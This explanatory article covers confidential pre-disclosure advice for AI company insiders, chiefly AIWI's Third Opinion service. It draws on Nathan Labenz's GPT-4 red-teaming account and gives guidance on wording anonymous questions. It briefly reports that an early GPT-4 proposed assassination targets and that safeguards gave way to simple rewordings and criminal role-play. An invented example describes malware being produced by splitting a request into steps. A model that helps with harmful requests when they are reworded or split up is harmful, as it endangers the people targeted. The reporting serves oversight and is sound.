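# Confidential advice for AI company insiders before they decide whether to report a concern

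## What is confidential advice before disclosure, and why do AI insiders want it?

Confidential advice before disclosure, or pre-disclosure advice, is help for someone who has seen something worrying at work and has not yet decided whether to tell anyone. An adviser can help them judge the concern, for example whether what they saw is really dangerous or out of line with what others do, and consider their options for acting on it. In the AI industry, insiders who might want this help include employees, former employees, contractors and outside testers who know things about a company that the public does not. The best documented service for them is Third Opinion, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project in Berlin, has run since December 2024. It passes an insider's question, without names or secrets, to independent experts and returns their answers.

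### A tester's doubts about GPT-4

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, faced this kind of uncertainty in late 2022, before Third Opinion existed. He was testing GPT-4 for its developer, OpenAI, months before the public had heard of the model. He first told the whole story in November 2023, in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and in a longer recording that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours rebroadcast on its podcast. He discussed it again in August 2025 with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his own AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. This is all Labenz's own account, and he keeps the other people in it anonymous. He is also not neutral about AIWI, since he has given it money, helped it raise more and done some volunteer work for it.

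Labenz's company was an OpenAI customer and got early access to the model in August 2022. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI let him into its "red team", a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave before release. By his account, the team had about 30 members, half of them active, and got little guidance from the company. He worked 80-hour weeks for two months. The first version of the model did whatever a user asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it eventually proposed assassinations and named targets. This was alarming but not yet a reason to escalate, because OpenAI had told him that it would not release the model in that form.

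Labenz was more bothered by the version labelled as safe. OpenAI told the testers to expect it to refuse every kind of unsafe request. It refused a blunt question about killing as many people as possible, but Labenz explains in 80,000 Hours' recording that it answered the same question after the simplest of rewordings. The staff replied that they could not reproduce the failure. Labenz did not think GPT-4 was strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported releasing it. He was worried because capability seemed to be growing much faster than control, and another model would follow. He asked what conditions the company had set for release, and what it would do if a stronger model stayed uncontrollable. The staff said they had a plan but could not tell him about it. He warned them that he would have to take the matter to someone beyond them, and they neither forbade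 nor encouraged it.

So Labenz asked some friends in AI safety research for advice. None of them had heard a credible summary of what GPT-4 could do. They shared his worry about the gap and advised him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board, which at the time governed the company through a nonprofit and included people known to be committed to safety. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, a fellow tester whom Labenz had also consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The company called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the red team, saying he had been talking to people outside OpenAI. The board member then wrote that Labenz had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the board would take the matter from there.

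A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used the weaker GPT-3.5 and had far more effective safeguards than the ones Labenz had tested. He took this as strong evidence that the company had been more serious than it had let him see. In 2025 he told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's refusal to answer questions had left him with an impression "way worse actually than the underlying reality". He did not withdraw all his criticism. One of his 2022 test prompts, which openly told the model to act as a criminal tricking a victim out of personal information, kept working through a year of updates.

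Labenz thinks that Third Opinion would have let him check his worry without giving OpenAI the reason it stated for dropping him, though he concedes that OpenAI might have dropped him anyway for skipping a level. That seems right, but the service's help would have had two limits. His friends could react to GPT-4 because he described it to them, and a service that refuses confidential information could not have passed that description on. It could have passed on a general question, such as how much control a developer should demonstrate before releasing a model of a given strength. Also, he was eventually calmed by OpenAI's plan to try its safeguards on a weaker model first, which no outside expert would have known about. Labenz could have learned from good advice whether his worry was reasonable given what he had seen, but not whether it was true.

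### Three channels, and the step before them

Koch describes whistleblowing broadly as an insider raising a concern or reporting misconduct to have it put right, usually bypassing middle management. The insider can disclose *internally* to a manager, a compliance office or the board; *externally* to a regulator; or *publicly* through the press or open publication. Labenz disclosed internally, and considered going public before deciding to wait.

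Most people raise a concern inside their company before taking it outside. On The Cognitive Revolution, Koch cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays awards to informants, showing that more than 70 percent of the people who came to it had first raised the matter within their company. Many of them probably did not think of themselves as whistleblowers at that point. But if an employee tells a manager about a worry the manager doesn't share, and then goes one level up, a bad performance review after that may be retaliation.

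Labenz had pictured the reporting channels as steps to take in order. Koch replied that most people see them that way, but the law works differently. Speaking from memory, he said that an informant who goes public before going to the SEC, for example, may lose the claim to an award. He also described a person at Google who reported research misconduct internally and later turned out to have legal protection, partly because the emails happened to contain the word "fraud". Advice at the start would have let the person choose that wording deliberately.

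Pre-disclosure advice comes before all three channels. When an insider makes an allegation through a reporting channel, somebody is supposed to investigate it. An insider who brings a question to an adviser decides what happens next, and can choose to do nothing.

Legal representation also differs from this kind of advice. A lawyer works for a client, can usually hear the confidential facts under attorney-client privilege, and explains the client's legal position. Whether a strange result from a safety experiment is cause for alarm is not a legal question, and Koch says insiders hold back from lawyers because they expect not to be understood. AIWI's *Contact Hub* states that most support organizations have no in-house AI expertise, and it offers AIWI's experts to fill the gap. AIWI has an obvious interest in there being such a gap, but the claim is plausible, since organizations that grew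 up around fraud and government waste are unlikely to employ machine-learning researchers.

Some services store a report until other people's reports match it. They address what the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) calls the "first-mover" problem, in which everyone waits for a colleague to go first. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, admitted that he waited many months for this reason before coming forward. GIJN presents the nonprofit Psst.org as one solution. Storing reports helps insiders who don't want to report alone, but those who can't tell whether they have anything to report need a different kind of help.

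### What an insider may not say

Two kinds of confidentiality make it harder for an insider to get a second opinion. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing whatever information it defines as confidential, which can include much more than trade secrets. In Labenz's case, the capabilities of an unannounced model may well qualify as a trade secret. The fact that only half the red team was doing any work probably doesn't, but an ordinary NDA could easily cover it.

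It is unclear whether Labenz had an NDA. He says that OpenAI neglected to have him sign one when he joined, and that people later disagreed about whether any agreement bound him. But he knew the company would not want him to talk, and it removed him for talking. An insider can therefore face consequences before any court decides whether a contract applies.

A third kind of contract, the *non-disparagement agreement*, forbids criticism even when it reveals no secrets. OpenAI required departing employees to sign one to keep equity they had already earned, and dropped the requirement after this became public in May 2024. The Information, which recounts this, also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing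 policies in 2025, one company, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

The insider has to talk to somebody to find out whether a concern is worth any risk, but talking is itself a risk.

### Why it is hard to tell

In older industries, employees can often check their doubts against established rules. An accountant who suspects that a colleague has booked revenue too early can read the standards and ask many outside accountants. AI has few settled standards. Koch gave the example of internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work before (or without) releasing it. When he spoke, nobody had established what was acceptable there, and outsiders could not see it happening. He also mentioned a senior person in a safety role at a leading AI company who rated their difficulty in judging a risk's severity as an extremely high barrier to speaking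 up. More junior staff often rated it lower. Koch guessed that this was because juniors get concrete problems to solve while seniors have to decide what the problems are, but said the pattern might come from a small sample.

Some conduct is worrying but legal. Koch said that one leading company had no working monitoring for misuse for three or four weeks after a major release because the system was broken. He did not name the company or say how he knew. He thought this was roughly fine for the time being but would be much less fine later on. Labenz gave another example, saying that Anthropic changed its safety policy a couple of days before launching a big model that the policy applied to. The change might have been a sensible correction or a way for the company to pass its own test, and an employee who knew only the dates could not tell which.

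The law offers such people limited protection. The Government Accountability Project, a US organization that supports whistleblowers, explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act and most similar laws cover reports of violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They don't cover policy disagreements or lesser misconduct, even when the concern is valid and important. Labenz's complaint that safety work was falling behind and that the next model might be dangerous would have been hard to fit into these categories.

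Company policies can be broader than the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of its questionnaire for AI companies, lists credible safety concerns as a possible subject for a report, even when they may not involve a breach of a specific policy. The institute also asks whether the company protects people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. All four answers shown are yes, though the companies are describing themselves. Even if the answers are accurate, insiders still face their original difficulty of judging whether their cause is reasonable.

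The way companies divide up knowledge can also leave insiders with only part of the picture. Koch had heard that OpenAI was relatively siloed, though he called this hearsay. Labenz recalled a departing OpenAI employee who wrote that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. Under those conditions, one team may know about a hazard and another about the safeguard, without either knowing about both. Koch thinks such secrecy also contributes to leaks, because people who can't get an answer inside and don't trust the internal channel go to the press, which makes the company more secretive.

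An insider deciding in these conditions can raise a false alarm or stay silent about something that turns out to matter. A false alarm can end the insider's career and ruin the company's reputation, and it makes the next warning easier to ignore. One respondent to AIWI's survey, in words that Koch had rephrased, feared "escalating minor issues into major crises". Labenz came fairly close to both mistakes. If he had gone to a newspaper in the autumn of 2022, he would have accused OpenAI of having no grip on safety, and he later judged that this would have been an overstatement. If he had kept quiet, a board member who had never tried GPT-4 would not have heard from him that it needed attention. On The Cognitive Revolution he recalled that deciding what to do had been consuming and "a little crazy making", and that he had to push away daydreams of being the hero on television. He thinks he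 handled it pretty well, but that with a little more stress from elsewhere in his life he might easily have made a much worse decision.

An outside opinion reduces both mistaken silence and false alarms only if the expert can tell serious concerns from minor ones based on what the insider can say. An expert who always says "take this seriously" will reduce silence but increase false alarms.

### What insiders told AIWI

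AIWI has tried to measure how common these difficulties are. Koch presented early results in August 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution, while the survey was still running. (AIWI's own press list dates the episode to August 2026, but the two men talk about OpenAI having announced GPT-5 the day before, which fixes it in 2025.) AIWI had made a separate link for each company and spread the links through its network and directly to individuals, and it had also put out a public call. It collected no names or contact details with the answers. Koch reported that:

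- roughly half of the respondents had low confidence in their own ability to assess risks;
- none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it;
- over 90 percent could not name a single organization that supports whistleblowers;
- 55 percent worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, and did not know about it;
- all of them wanted companies to publish those policies.

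Koch did not say how many people answered, and the number matters. If only ten did, then even if they were a random sample of all insiders, an even split would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all insiders disagreeing. With 50 respondents, that last figure drops to about 6 percent. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to see the most serious problems, so a few dozen respondents would be a respectable sample, but there is no way to tell whether AIWI had that many.

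The sample was also not random. People chose to answer a survey about whistleblowing from an organization that supports whistleblowers, and many got the link through that organization's contacts. People with grievances or doubts were presumably more likely to respond, so the figures for lack of confidence in government and support for publishing policies are probably too high. The share who couldn't name a support organization may be too low, because people who hear of a survey through a whistleblowing group's network are more likely than other insiders to know of such a group. It is hard to guess whether the share who doubted their own judgment, about half, is too high or too low, because the topic attracts both people who are unsure and people who are already convinced that something is wrong.

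The figures are still some evidence that these problems exist, though they can't show what share of AI employees have them. A number of people inside AI companies said in the survey that they could not judge what they were seeing and did not know whom to ask. Some said they knew of no option except going straight to a journalist. Speaking anonymously does seem common. A collection of cases that AIWI published later documents six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside leading AI companies and big technology firms.

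A second survey may do better. In 2026 AIWI invited employees of six companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, how they evaluate concerns and the channels open to them. According to AIWI's survey page, Coventry University helped develop the survey and the university's ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls the entry points, asks trivia that only someone inside the company would know, and looks for contradictory answers. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the form, which seems to conflict with the same page's promise of "no metadata collection". These checks don't address self-selection, because a real employee with an unusual interest in the subject will pass all of them. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer. AIWI has promised a report, but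 its *Research and News* page listed none in July 2026.

### From an open letter to a service

The best-known public demand for outside help came on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by thirteen current and former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that three of the field's most prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation. Their second principle asked companies to give employees a verifiably anonymous way to take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

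AIWI was already at work by then, under the name OAISIS. It says it was founded in early 2024 and is hosted by Whistleblower Netzwerk, a long-established German nonprofit. Koch took up the subject because he was worried about an arms race between AI developers; employees' troubles had little to do with it at first. Companies that compete over many rounds can hold back together only if each can believe the others' claims about speed and safety, and those claims are more believable when insiders can speak up. The fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023 persuaded him to hurry. During 2024 he and his colleagues talked to well over 100 people, mostly AI governance researchers, with some insiders. People kept raising the question of how to get an expert's opinion on something worrying without revealing confidential information or making a disclosure. AIWI still gives that question as the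 reason for the service on its *Third Opinion* page.

OAISIS launched Third Opinion, which it developed with one of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers, on 12 December 2024. In its press release, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), OAISIS referred to the June letter and warned that asking friends or approaching outside experts directly could be unsafe. The release included an endorsement from William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had spoken out against non-disparagement agreements and testified in the US Senate. The letter's signatories had wanted companies to create a way for concerns to reach an independent body. OAISIS instead set up its service without waiting for the companies. The service takes questions rather than reports, so an insider can use it and then decide not to report anything.

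## How does Third Opinion handle a question?

To explain its service, AIWI made up an insider called Tom. He works at Omega AI Labs, which runs evaluations on its models (tests of what they can do and how they behave) but doesn't publish the results. Tom feels that a company of Omega's size should perhaps publish them. But he may be overreacting, and he doesn't want outsiders to find out what Omega does.

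Tom's story is part of a detailed account of the procedure that AIWI had on its website in August 2025. AIWI's home page, *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, has a shorter outline from July 2026 that begins with the same steps. So the procedure has probably changed little since 2025, though details such as waiting times may be different.

### Sending the question

AIWI asks insiders to check, before they submit anything, that they can answer yes to four questions:

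1. Is the question about the development or deployment of frontier AI models, meaning the most advanced ones?
2. Is there a worry behind it that the insider's organization may be acting against the public interest, or may do so in future?
3. Is the worry still unknown to the public?
4. Is the insider worried about approaching experts directly?

Tom can answer yes to all four. The second condition doesn't require the conduct to be illegal or even dangerous. AIWI's examples range from a company that doesn't follow up its red team's findings to one that is automating AI research without oversight, and AIWI's long list of topics includes lobbying, fair pay and environmental impact.

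The fourth condition is odder because it depends on how much danger the insider already sees in asking around. Labenz told The Cognitive Revolution that he wasn't really hiding his conversations with friends in AI safety. He might well have said he saw no danger in them, yet OpenAI removed him over those conversations. The condition is unlikely to turn many such people away, because AIWI tells anyone who is uncertain to submit the question anyway and promises to tell them if it is out of scope.

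Tom submits his question from his own computer, through a browser that uses Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" He doesn't have to give his name or his employer's. AIWI asks him only to confirm that he is honestly looking for help and to say what type of organization he works for, so that it can look for independent experts.

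In return, Tom gets login credentials and writes them down. AIWI keeps no email addresses, so it cannot notify him when there is a reply. It advises new users to log in every one or two days, and Tom logs in after two days. An insider who forgets to check may delay the process without knowing it.

Lawyers and journalists can also use the service if they are working with somebody whose claims need checking. If a journalist sends the question, the insider may already have disclosed the facts, and the experts are helping the journalist assess a story.

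### Making it answerable

The staff reply through the same tool and offer Tom a call over anonymous calling software. AIWI tells users to leave the camera off and not to give their real name. It is a little unclear whether the call is optional. The staff offer it in Tom's story, while AIWI's general instructions describe it as the normal next step. But AIWI's ten-step summary mentions only contact through the tool, and the founders said at the service's launch in December 2024 that users would never have to leave the platform. An insider who would rather not speak to anyone can presumably do everything in writing.

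On the call, Tom and the staff rework his question, because an expert who knows nothing about the lab can say little more than "it depends." They replace it with questions about what the answer depends on. Which factors should decide whether a lab publishes evaluations of its models' capabilities? In which circumstances should it publish or withhold them? What have leading labs done publicly so far? These are *threshold questions*, which ask in general terms where acceptable practice ends. The insider can then apply the answers to facts that stay private.

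Tom and the staff also choose the experts together. Tom knows of two independent researchers whose opinion he would like, and the staff know of a third. Koch explained on The Cognitive Revolution that insiders shouldn't have to rely on AIWI knowing the experts in their field better than they do. AIWI recruits experts for each question and doesn't guarantee that it will find any.

The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. By default, Tom doesn't learn who they are. He can ask to learn an expert's identity, which requires that expert's consent, and he can refuse to let his question go to anyone whose identity he doesn't know.

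### What comes back

The experts send their answers to AIWI, which passes them on to Tom. His follow-up questions travel the same way, so neither side needs to know who the other is. This makes the conversation slow. If an expert wants to know how capable the model is, they have to put the question in writing, and Tom has to work out whether he can answer without pointing to Omega.

At the launch, the founders also described an optional Delphi round, for cases where there was enough time and everybody consented. In a Delphi exercise, experts first answer separately, then see each other's answers and can revise their own. This could help Tom if his three researchers disagreed, because he can't bring them together to discuss the question, and he might not be able to tell from three separate answers whether one of them had overlooked something. If they still disagreed after reading each other's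 answers, he would know that the question was unsettled. If they converged, it would help him to read their first answers too, because experts sometimes give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded. AIWI didn't mention the Delphi round in its August 2025 account, so it may no longer offer one.

AIWI doesn't say what Tom's experts told him. They might have said that publication matters most when a model is widely used and scores highly on dangerous abilities, and that some results should stay private because they would help attackers. They might also have listed companies that publish such results when they release a model. AIWI warns that answers about precedent draw only on public information, so Tom could have found that list himself with some patience. Criteria for when to publish would be more useful to him, because he was unsure what standard to hold Omega to.

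Tom would still have to apply their advice alone, because the experts don't know the question is about Omega and can't check the facts. Only he can say how capable Omega's models are, and he may not know whether the company has privately shown its results to a government or outside testers, or whether it has a good reason for withholding them.

AIWI's version of the story ends with Tom using the guidance to convince his team to change its policy. He does this without a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter, a useful reminder that an insider can act on advice without accusing anybody. However, the story only covers the case where Tom was right to worry. He could just as well have learned that Omega's practice was normal for a company in its position and gone back to work, which is the kind of result AIWI says elsewhere that it hopes for. The story also doesn't cover what Tom would say if a colleague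 asked where he got his new arguments, which could be awkward.

### How long it takes

AIWI warns that answers can take weeks, though it will try to go faster if the matter requires it. While waiting, users should log in every three to five days. Tom's timetable is confusing because in one step the staff gather the answers over three weeks, and in the next the experts reply a few days after they get the question. These can both be true if the staff spend most of the three weeks finding the experts and getting them to accept the terms.

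An insider should probably allow a month for the whole process, including the first exchange of messages, the call and one round of follow-up questions. It makes sense to keep logging in during that time, because AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity.

A month's wait is fine for a question like Tom's. Omega has presumably been keeping its evaluations to itself for some time, and a few more weeks would do little harm. A month is also fine for doubts about how a company staffs its safety team or handles criticism. But a month is much too long if the company plans to release the model next week, if an intruder is in its systems now, or if someone may be about to delete the evidence.

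The process can also take too long for an employee with a contract to sign. One of AIWI's sample questions is what kind of non-disparagement clause would be unusual or illegal, especially in an exit agreement that affects equity. People tend to see such clauses when they are leaving and have a deadline for signing, so they need a lawyer that week. Someone who notices an intruder needs the company's security team. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that insiders can skip the questions to experts and ask AIWI directly which support organization would suit them, which may save time.

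Insiders can partly avoid the delay by asking early. AIWI's example questions include one about which signs, in a given area, would warrant immediate escalation. Someone who works on a model's safeguards could ask this months before a release, when nothing is wrong yet, and already have an answer if one of the signs appeared.

### Who decides what happens

AIWI promises never to act on a question without the insider's explicit consent. Staff also need the insider's consent each time they share the question with someone else. The insider can stop the process at any point by logging in and saying so, without giving a reason.

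Users don't have to act on what they learn, either. Max Nebl, who founded the organization with Koch, said in OAISIS's launch announcement that each person "retains all the power of how to proceed, if at all". An answer can still make it harder to do nothing. Tom could live with a vague feeling that Omega should be more open, but he might find it harder to ignore three researchers who all said that a lab in Omega's position ought to publish.

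Stopping doesn't make the experts forget a question they have already read, and AIWI says it may inform their own research as long as they keep the source secret. The founders also acknowledged at the launch that a court might force them to hand over conversations they had not yet deleted, which is one reason they tell users to leave out confidential facts.

AIWI doesn't mention any exception to its consent rule for emergencies. If a question made it seem likely that people were about to get hurt, the staff could urge the insider to act, but they have promised not to act themselves. There is a good case for this rule, because insiders who feared that AIWI might act without their consent wouldn't write to it, and staff who don't know which company is involved couldn't do much anyway. But the rule leaves the whole decision to one person, who came to the service because they didn't trust their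 own judgment.

### From second opinion to legal help

When OAISIS launched Third Opinion in December 2024, the service offered only an assessment. Nebl said the organization was "focused solely on helping AI professionals understand their situation". A week later, the founders said it was not quite a whistleblowing service, and they didn't want anyone to share confidential information through it. They were happy to talk about whistleblower support organizations with interested users, but this was not part of the procedure.

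By August 2025, once a user was satisfied with the answers, AIWI offered to connect them with a support organization where they could share confidential facts under legal privilege. In its account that month, AIWI also said that Third Opinion did not provide whistleblowing support. These statements are compatible because Third Opinion is only one of AIWI's projects, but a nervous employee reading both might be unsure what using the service would involve.

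Koch was more direct on The Cognitive Revolution that month, saying that AIWI would connect an insider who was still worried after the experts' answers to lawyers who work for free. He said it would also bring in the experts to explain the technical side to the lawyers where the law permitted it. Labenz added that AIWI could sometimes help arrange money for legal costs. Koch also said that AIWI had supplied specially secured devices to people at risk.

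In July 2026 AIWI presented all this on its home page as a single path with five steps, most of them with a stated purpose:

| Step | Purpose, according to AIWI |
|---|---|
| Submit a question | To help people who are unsure whether to be concerned and don't want to reveal anything confidential |
| Receive expert opinions | To settle the worry, it is hoped, without any commitment to go further |
| Connect with specialized legal support | To explain rights, risks and options early, because most insiders look for support far too late |
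| Introduce the experts to the legal organization, where the law permits, and help to find funding | To add AI expertise to the organization's experience with whistleblowers, and to cover costs |
| Follow guidance on privacy and security | To protect the insider along the way |

The order fits what an insider can safely say at each step. In the version of its Contact Hub from the same month, AIWI warns that conversations with it about finding a support organization are not legally privileged and could be disclosed in legal proceedings. An insider therefore starts with a general question that contains no secrets, and tells the full story only after reaching a lawyer.

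According to the Contact Hub, people who suspect a problem or are unsure should use Third Opinion, and people who believe they have found one can go to a support organization, which will never require them to disclose anything. Those organizations also help people who don't know whether anyone has broken a law, so an insider who is sure that a practice is harmful but doubts that it is illegal can go straight to the lawyers there.

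### Can one organization do both?

A critic could object that AIWI can't judge concerns neutrally while also helping people pursue them. Its mission, according to the headline on its home page, is to support employees in raising concerns, and it campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection. It can show donors a successful disclosure much more easily than a worry that went away. In its August 2025 account, AIWI also wrote that only exceptionally thoughtful and capable leaders can resist the short-term benefits of skimping on safety. Staff who believe this help word the questions and choose the experts, and could bias the answers without meaning to.

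AIWI has some protection against this. The opinions come from outside experts, and AIWI says it shares the companies' interest in avoiding false alarms. It also has a selfish reason to avoid them, because a few embarrassing cases would make both insiders and regulators stop listening. Its intentions are still hard to verify from outside, but AIWI could make its neutrality much easier to believe by publishing how many users came away reassured.

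Only insiders who are still worried reach the point where AIWI introduces the experts to lawyers, and they will naturally prefer to bring the expert who agreed with them. But a lawyer deciding whether to take a case needs to hear from the expert who thought the practice was fine. AIWI doesn't say whether it would introduce both. An expert who has already called a practice alarming in answer to a general question may also be slow to change their mind if the actual facts turn out to be milder.

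Companies may also react badly. An employee caught using the 2024 service could say they had only wanted to understand something. But when the same website also offers a lawyer and help with funding, a suspicious employer may decide that the employee was preparing a complaint. AIWI insists that it is not an enemy of AI companies, but the employee's job could be affected if the employer disagrees.

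The argument for combining expert opinions with legal advice is that insiders may need more help after an expert tells them a concern is serious. Under the 2024 procedure, they would have had to find a lawyer on their own, then explain the technical problem again to someone who might not understand it. A lawyer might also have warned Labenz that consulting his friends would put his place on the red team at risk. The 2026 service is probably better for insiders whose concerns turn out to be serious, but the 2024 version was less risky for those whose concerns turned out to be unfounded, because it gave employers less reason to think they were building a case.

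## How can a question be useful without exposing a secret or its author?

An insider who writes to Third Opinion has to tell the experts enough to get a useful answer, but every detail makes it easier for a reader to work out who is asking or what the employer is keeping quiet. Secure software can hide where a message came from, but the experts still have to read the question, so what it gives away depends largely on how the insider words it.

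### AIWI's rules for wording a question

AIWI tells users to leave out confidential and personal information, and to word the question so that it doesn't reveal who they are or where they work. It suggests they consider whether a knowledgeable teammate who read the question could tell where it came from. Within those limits, they should be as specific as they can, because a broad question gets a generic answer or none.

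Imagining a colleague reading the question is a good test, since a question that would mean nothing to a journalist may be obvious to someone who works with the insider. The test is hard to pass because the details that make a question specific to the insider's worry are often the ones a colleague would recognize.

AIWI provides three kinds of template, with blanks for the insider to fill in:

- **Threshold:** What control would be appropriate in a given area, and what does that depend on? Which signs would show that there is a problem, or call for immediate escalation?
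- **Benchmarking:** What have leading labs done publicly? What would be standard in this area, and what would be far below standard?
- **Evaluation:** How worrying would a certain behavior be in a certain context, and what would make it more or less worrying?

The insider can also tell the experts which aspects to concentrate on or ignore, which may save a round of slow correspondence.

Evaluation questions are the riskiest, because the insider has to describe the behavior and its context, which may themselves be secret. Benchmarking questions are much safer, but a practice can be common to every lab and still be dangerous. Threshold questions are often the best compromise, because the insider doesn't have to send the facts.

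### Rewriting a revealing question

Suppose that Tom, AIWI's invented employee of Omega AI Labs, has an equally invented colleague called Ana. She writes this first draft:

> I'm on Omega's misuse team. On 3 March our tests showed that Kestrel, the coding model we release next month, writes working malware in about one attempt in five if the user splits the request into small steps. Our director cancelled the retest to keep the release date. Is that reckless?

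An expert could say a lot in response to Ana's message, but it reveals an unreleased product, its launch date and its main weakness, and only a few people could have written it.

She starts by removing the names and dates:

> A lab's tests showed that its unreleased coding model writes working malware in about one attempt in five if the user splits the request into small steps. A director cancelled the retest to keep the release date. Is that reckless?

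The expert can no longer check whether Omega's published safety policy promised a retest, or compare Kestrel with Omega's earlier models. Ana also gets less protection than she might think, because the question still includes the test result and the trick that produced it, and anyone at Omega who knew about the cancelled retest would recognize the story at once.

Next she removes the result, the trick and the director's decision:

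> How worrying would it be if a lab found a weakness in a coding model's safeguards against misuse, then released the model without testing it again?

The expert can't do much with this evaluation question. They don't know whether the weakness works one time in five or one time in ten thousand, and they can't consider why the lab skipped the retest, so they can only answer that it depends. The question still hints at an accusation, and if only one lab is expected to release a coding model soon, the expert may guess which lab it is.

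Finally, Ana removes the accusation:

> When tests find a weakness in a coding model's safeguards against misuse, how should the lab decide whether to test again before release? Which results should delay a release? What would be far below standard practice?

The expert now can't say whether anyone at Omega did anything wrong, but they can list what the decision should depend on, such as how often the attack works, how much skill it takes, how much damage the malware could do and whether another safeguard would stop it. They might say that a success rate above one in a hundred should delay the release unless a separate filter catches the output. Ana knows that Omega's rate is one in five and can find out whether a filter would catch the output, so she can apply this advice without telling anyone outside the company either fact.

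So the last version reveals less than the one before it and will probably get a better answer. Ana could write it because she already knew roughly what mattered. If she had seen a strange pattern in the model's behavior and didn't know what it meant, she would need somebody to look at the pattern, and a general question would be a poor substitute.

### How a few details single out a person

A few details can greatly narrow down who asked a question, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 3,000 insiders are spread equally over six labs, and each lab has 25 teams of equal size. Each team then has 20 people, so if a question mentions an event that a quarter of one team knew about, only five people on that team could have asked it from their own knowledge.

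| What the reader knows about the author | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at one of the six labs | 3,000 |
| Works at a particular lab | 500 |
| Works on a particular team there | 20 |
| Knew about the event | 5 |

None of these details identifies the author by itself, but together they shrink the group by a factor of 600 because their effects multiply. The same thing happens over a correspondence. Ana may answer three follow-up questions from an expert, adding something harmless each time, and end up with a description that fits only her. Before each reply, she should therefore imagine her colleague reading the whole exchange, not just her latest message.

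The table assumes a stranger who knows only what Ana discloses. A manager at Omega who recognizes the event already knows the lab and the team, and so starts at the last row. Removing the names might leave a stranger with thousands of candidates, but the manager would still have five, so it did little to protect Ana.

The manager can also narrow down the five. One of them may have objected when the director cancelled the retest, and another may have been on vacation. Colleagues might recognize a favorite phrase. The company may have records of who opened the test report and who came to the meeting. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive, warned about "the intense digital and physical surveillance of employees" in a webinar reported by GIJN. He was explaining why people can no longer walk out with suitcases of documents, but an employer could use the same surveillance to find out who had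 asked a question. The employer can stop trusting someone without proof, and it may suspect the wrong person, so the other four are at risk too.

All this matters only if the question gets back to the company. Third Opinion's experts have to promise confidentiality, so this is less likely. But AI safety is a small field, and the experts may well have friends at the labs. Word can still get back to the company, as Labenz found out on OpenAI's red team.

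### Secrets that don't need a name

A question can also reveal a secret without revealing who asked it. Suppose somebody asks what precautions a lab should take when a model rewrites its own training code overnight without human review. No reader could trace this to a person, but a competitor would learn that some lab has probably got this to work, which could be worth a great deal. The information may be a trade secret whether or not anyone can tell whose it is.

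Even a well-made threshold question suggests that someone had a reason to ask it. An expert who received AIWI's sample question about non-disparagement clauses in April 2024, a month before OpenAI's use of them became public, could reasonably have guessed that some AI company was threatening departing employees' equity. They would have had less reason to guess that it was OpenAI, and the question would still have been worth asking. But an insider who wants to hide that a practice exists at all, as Tom did with Omega's unpublished evaluations, has to ask a broader question than an insider who only wants to hide where it happens.

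### How lawyers ask each other for help

Lawyers face a similar problem when they want advice from a colleague at another firm, because they must keep their client's information confidential. The American Bar Association's model rules let them discuss a hypothetical case, as long as the listener isn't reasonably likely to work out who the client is or what the situation is. In its 1998 Formal Opinion 98-411, the association's ethics committee applied this principle to conversations between individual lawyers.

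In *Can We Talk*, a critical commentary on that opinion, Moss and Bridge (1999) explain that the committee did not object to purely legal questions or truly anonymous hypotheticals. But if the colleague might foreseeably connect the facts to the client later, and the facts could harm or embarrass the client, the lawyer must get the client's consent before asking.

The committee also considered what happens when a disguise fails. In its example, a lawyer asks a colleague a hypothetical tax question without first getting a promise of confidentiality. Later, a new client hires the colleague for a divorce, and the colleague realizes that the tax question was about the client's spouse. The committee concluded that the colleague could take the case and use the information against the spouse. Moss and Bridge call the example "stark, even shocking". They think its lesson is that lawyers should always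 get a promise when asking for advice and never make one when giving it. Third Opinion avoids this standoff by requiring the promise first.

A promise doesn't stop an expert from recognizing the facts, though. Suppose an expert answers the second rewriting of Ana's question in March, and in May a newspaper reports that Kestrel is writing malware for criminals. The expert will probably realize where the question came from. Ana can't predict such a report, so she needs a question that people at several labs could plausibly have asked.

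The American Bar Association returned to the subject in Formal Opinion 511, about email lists on which lawyers ask large groups for help. In the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), the ethics committee tells lawyers not to post even an abstract question without the client's consent if a reader could probably infer the client or the situation "then or later". It gives several circumstances in which a hypothetical is likely to fail:

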